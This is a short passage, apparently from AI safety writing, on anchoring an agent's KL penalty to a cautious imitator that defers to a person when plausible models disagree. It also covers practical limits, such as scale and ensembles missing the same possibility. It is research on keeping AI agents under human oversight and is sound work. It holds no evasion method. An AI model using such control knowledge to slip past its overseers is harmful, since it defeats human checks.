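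One proposal is to anchor the KL penalty to the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) instead. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns it. If three models put an action at 5, 1 and 0 per cent, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person.

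The agent would need help less often as it learned, but might never stop needing it. It would also give up some of the benefits of acting in ways no person would. No one yet has a practical way to build the imitator at the scale of a language model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility.
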